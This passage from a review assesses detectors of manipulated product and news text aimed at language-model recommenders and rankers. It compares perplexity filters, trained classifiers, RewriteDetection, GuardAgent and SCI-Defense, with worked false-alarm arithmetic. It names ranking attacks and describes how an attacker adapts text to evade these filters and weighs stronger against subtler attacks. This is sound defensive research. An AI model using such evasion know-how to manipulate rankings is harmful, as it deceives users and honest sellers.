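Yang and colleagues set a perplexity threshold that flagged less than 1% of honest texts, then tested it on the six title attacks from the study by Zhang and colleagues. The filter caught 2% of the attacked titles for Amazon musical instruments and 1% of the attacked business names on Yelp, which is little better than flagging 1% of texts at random. BertAttack had more than tripled the mean perplexity of sports titles in the original study, but most attacked titles probably still fall below the threshold. To pass 99% of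 honest titles, the threshold has to be higher than the perplexity of nearly all the odd brand names and model numbers.

In long descriptions, normal wording can hide a short broken string by lowering the average perplexity. Yu and colleagues therefore measured perplexity in blocks of ten tokens and used the highest value. This makes the filter more sensitive to broken text, but they found that a threshold set in one domain could still miss unnatural strings in another.

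Neither version catches a rewrite that is smoother than the original. LANCE's news rewrites had lower perplexity than the articles they replaced, so a filter that flags only high perplexity would be more likely to flag the originals. The perplexity of other fluent attacks overlaps with that of honest text. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), which describes the AttChain search attack from an earlier section, used GPT-2 to compare the attack's documents with the originals. The overlap was so large that any threshold would either miss many attacks or flag many originals.

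A platform could also flag unusually low perplexity. That would catch some of LANCE's rewrites, along with honest text that happens to be predictable.

### Classifiers trained on known rewrites

Zhao and colleagues used the low perplexity of LANCE's rewrites to build a detector. They used GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each token in a mix of original and rewritten articles. They then trained a small neural network on 70% of the texts to distinguish rewrites from originals by these probabilities, and tested it on the rest.

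The classifier was more than 70% accurate on the rewrites made for NAML, which uses titles and abstracts. It was less accurate on the rewrites for NRMS and LSTUR, which don't use abstracts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a title has too few tokens to give the classifier much information. If so, the method would also work poorly on six-word product titles.

ATR's rewrites, which had a separate classifier, were easier to detect. Each classifier was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect, so the results don't show how it would perform on rewrites by a different model.

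Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, a paper on TextSimu presented at the SIGIR conference in 2025, also check whether the text promotes the item. Their method, RewriteDetection, splits an item's text in two. A language model reads the first part and writes several possible second parts, which the detector compares with the real one in two ways:

- The machine-text score measures how many word sequences the real and predicted second parts share. A language model's text is easier for another language model to predict, so a high overlap suggests machine writing.
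- The promotion score measures how much the number of recommendations changes when a predicted second part replaces the real one, as a share of all recommendations.

The detector multiplies the second score by a weight β, adds it to the first, and flags the item if the total exceeds 0.1. The formula for the first score counts shared word sequences, so a paraphrase with the same meaning could score low, even though Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as semantic.

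They tested it on TextSimu's rewrites:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Recall of the best fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 94.8% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Instruments | 93.4% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| Office | 94.8% | 96.2% | 87.5% |

Recall is the share of manipulated texts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are manipulated. Language models that had not been trained on examples of the attack had a recall of only 63% to 68%.

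These are strong results, but the promotion score may contribute little to them. In the paper's main comparison of attacks, TextSimu at best put a target in the top 50 for 7.4% of users. Since each user has 50 slots, the target filled about 0.15% of all recommendations. Even if the predicted text brought this to zero, the promotion score would be about 0.0015, and β would have to be about 67 for that score alone to reach the threshold. With a much smaller β, RewriteDetection mostly detects machine-written text.

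Yang and colleagues' GuardAgent uses a set of written rules to spot manipulated text. During training, GPT-3.5 tries to pick the manipulated text from pairs of honest and attacked texts. GPT-5 then reviews several mistakes together and revises the rules. To check a new listing, GPT-5 uses the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples.

GuardAgent caught 88% of attacked Amazon titles and flagged 3% of honest ones. On Yelp, it caught 68% and flagged 1%. It was worst at detecting word swaps, which also best survived GPT-3.5's corrections. This suggests that swapped words are hard for a language model to recognise and repair, although the two studies used different models and data.

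The main test used new examples of the six attacks GuardAgent had trained on, so it measures performance on known kinds of manipulation. GuardAgent also caught every example of a seventh attack it had not trained on, but that attack's text was full of exclamation marks and open demands for a high ranking, so it was an easier test than a fluent new attack would be.

### Why most flagged listings may be honest

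Most of these tests contain far more manipulated text than a real marketplace would. When manipulation is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they did for the moderators in the previous section.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 listings are manipulated, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 30% of honest listings. It flags 70 of the 100 manipulated listings and 2,970 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 3,040 flagged listings, only 2.3% are manipulated.

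This detector would have 70% accuracy on an even mix of honest and manipulated texts, but so would one that catches 45% of manipulated texts and flags 5% of honest ones. The second would flag 540 listings, of which 45, or about 8%, are manipulated. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy, so their result doesn't show which kind of detector they built.

The next table applies the same calculation to published results. The false-alarm rate for RewriteDetection is an estimate from its precision and recall on beauty products, and assumes that half the test texts were manipulated. The SCI-Defense row averages its results on two kinds of attack.

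| Detector | Manipulated texts caught | Honest texts flagged | Flagged per 10,000 listings | Share of flagged listings that are manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no examples or rules (Amazon) | 32% | 2% | 230 | 14% |
| RewriteDetection (beauty) | 93% | about 5% | about 590 | 16% |
| GuardAgent (Amazon) | 88% | 3% | 385 | 23% |
| SCI-Defense | 93% | 1.2% | 212 | 44% |

The rows come from different texts and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But if 1% of listings were manipulated, the detector in every row would flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flagged listing, as Yang and colleagues recommend for decisions with serious consequences, but automatic removal would harm honest sellers much more.

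Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more attacks. If the hypothetical detector caught every manipulated listing but flagged 30% of honest ones, only 3.3% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 70% of manipulated listings and flagged 1% of honest ones, 41% of its flags would be correct.

### Machine-written text isn't necessarily manipulated

Many honest sellers use language models to write or tidy their listings, and a detector of machine-written text will flag those listings too. Suppose that 40% of the honest listings above are machine-written, as are all 100 manipulated ones. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag 4,060 listings, and only 2.5% of them would be manipulated. Better recognition of machine writing can't fix this, because the detector identifies machine writing rather than manipulation.

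Detectors of machine writing also have to keep up with new models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studies this problem in scientific abstracts, partly by testing a commercial detector on rewrites by 23 model versions. The study sets the thresholds of its own detectors to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a marketplace would also need the false-alarm rate for honest listings written with a language model's help. The tests of LANCE's classifier and RewriteDetection don't report this rate.

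A sudden rise in rank isn't proof of manipulation. *GEO-Bench* compared 15 ways of changing a product or document so that a language model ranks it higher, including ordinary rewriting styles, such as adding statistics, which a writer can use without seeing the ranking system. The six strongest styles gained an average of 0.7 to 1.1 places in a list of ten. Three attacks that used the model's internal parameters to manipulate the ranking gained no more than 0.3 places, although they had not been tuned to the exact ranking prompt.

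Yu and colleagues' system, SCI-Defense, looks for persuasion instead. It uses a language model to score each text on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors and stories that lead the reader to a conclusion. Yu and colleagues instruct the model to give low scores to ordinary uses of these devices, such as citing a single safety certification. Two simpler checks look for broken strings and exaggerated relevance.

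The system caught 89.6% of attacks that imitate reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitate customer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It caught 97.5% and 100% of these attacks, respectively, on Amazon listings, but only 50% and 77% on web passages.

A persuasion detector is well suited to these attacks because they add long, openly persuasive arguments to a description. Yu and colleagues found that the system fails on attacks that raise a listing's rank without persuasive argument, such as by making it seem more relevant. It also doesn't use persuasion scores to judge whether a claim is true. TextSimu's false statement that a soap is quad-milled contains no argument, so this kind of detector would probably miss it.

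### Combining exposure with the chance of detection

A seller gains nothing from an attack if the platform removes the listing before anyone sees it. The simplest way to include this is

expected exposure = exposure under attack × chance that the listing stays up

In an invented example, a stronger attack reaches 3% of users and a subtler one reaches 2%. If the platform catches the subtler attack 10% of the time, that attack's expected exposure is 2% × 0.9 = 1.8%. The stronger attack has the same expected exposure when 3% × (1 − p) = 1.8%, where p is its detection rate, which gives p = 40%. The stronger attack is therefore better for the seller only if the platform catches it less than 40% of the time.

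The platform's response changes the result. If the original text reaches 0.5% of users and the platform restores it instead of removing the listing, the subtler attack's expected exposure is 1.85%. It then gets more exposure than the stronger attack once the stronger attack's detection rate passes 46%. Restoring the text is fairer to sellers flagged by mistake, but it hardly deters attackers, because even a seller whose attack is always caught keeps the original 0.5%. With removal, the stronger attack's expected exposure falls below that of the original text once its detection rate passes 83%.

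Published results show the same difference. *GEO-Bench* replaces each flagged text with the original and calculates the average remaining gain. With filters that flag 6% of original texts, several of the strong rewrites and an attack that repeatedly queries the ranking system kept most of their gains. Yu and colleagues instead move flagged items to the bottom of the list. Without an attack, the target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries. The two kinds of attack raised that share to 47.0% and 66.7%, but with the detector running it fell to 9.7% and 3.6%, so on average a seller would have done better without attacking.

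Multiplying average exposure by the average chance of staying up can be misleading if some listings are easier to catch than others. Suppose one attacked listing reaches 5% of users, another reaches 1%, and the detector catches one of them. Multiplying the averages gives 3% × 0.5 = 1.5%, but the true average is 0.5% if the detector always catches the first listing and 2.5% if it always catches the second. Researchers therefore need to apply the detector to each listing before averaging, as *GEO-Bench* does. Yu and colleagues' detector caught 96.1% of the attacks that had pushed an item into the top three, slightly more than its 93% rate for all attacks, so using the overall rate would have overstated the exposure those attackers kept.

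Which attack gains more exposure also depends on how long it runs. Suppose the platform makes a fresh check at the start of each week, with a 10% chance of removing the stronger attack and a 2.5% chance of removing the subtler one. The stronger attack has the higher total expected exposure for the first ten weeks, and the subtler one overtakes it in the eleventh. A seller with stock to clear this month would therefore choose the stronger attack, while one building a lasting business would choose the subtler one. This example suits random inspections or customer complaints better than automatic detectors, because a program that has passed a text once will usually pass it again until someone updates the program.

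### When attackers adapt to the detector

The detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who knows the detector can treat it as another constraint and submit only text that passes.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on malicious documents aimed at systems that retrieve text for a language model. The documents initially had higher perplexity than honest ones, but after the researchers adapted them to the filter, their perplexity fell into the range of fluent text. The researchers concluded that such a filter is inadequate as a main defence.

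A detector can reduce exposure even if the attacker always gets past it. Suppose the attacker's most effective text reaches 3% of users, but the most effective text that passes the detector reaches only 2.2%. The detector never flags this attacker, so its measured detection rate is zero, yet it prevents more than a quarter of the exposure. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to run the same attack with and without the detector as a constraint and compare the highest exposure achieved.

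The 2025 test of StealthRank on coffee machines came close to this comparison. Avoiding promotional words barely changed the product's rank, so that attacker could have evaded a filter for those words with almost no loss of rank. The tests of LANCE's classifier, RewriteDetection and GuardAgent include no such comparison, so they can't show how much exposure an attacker would lose by adapting to those detectors.
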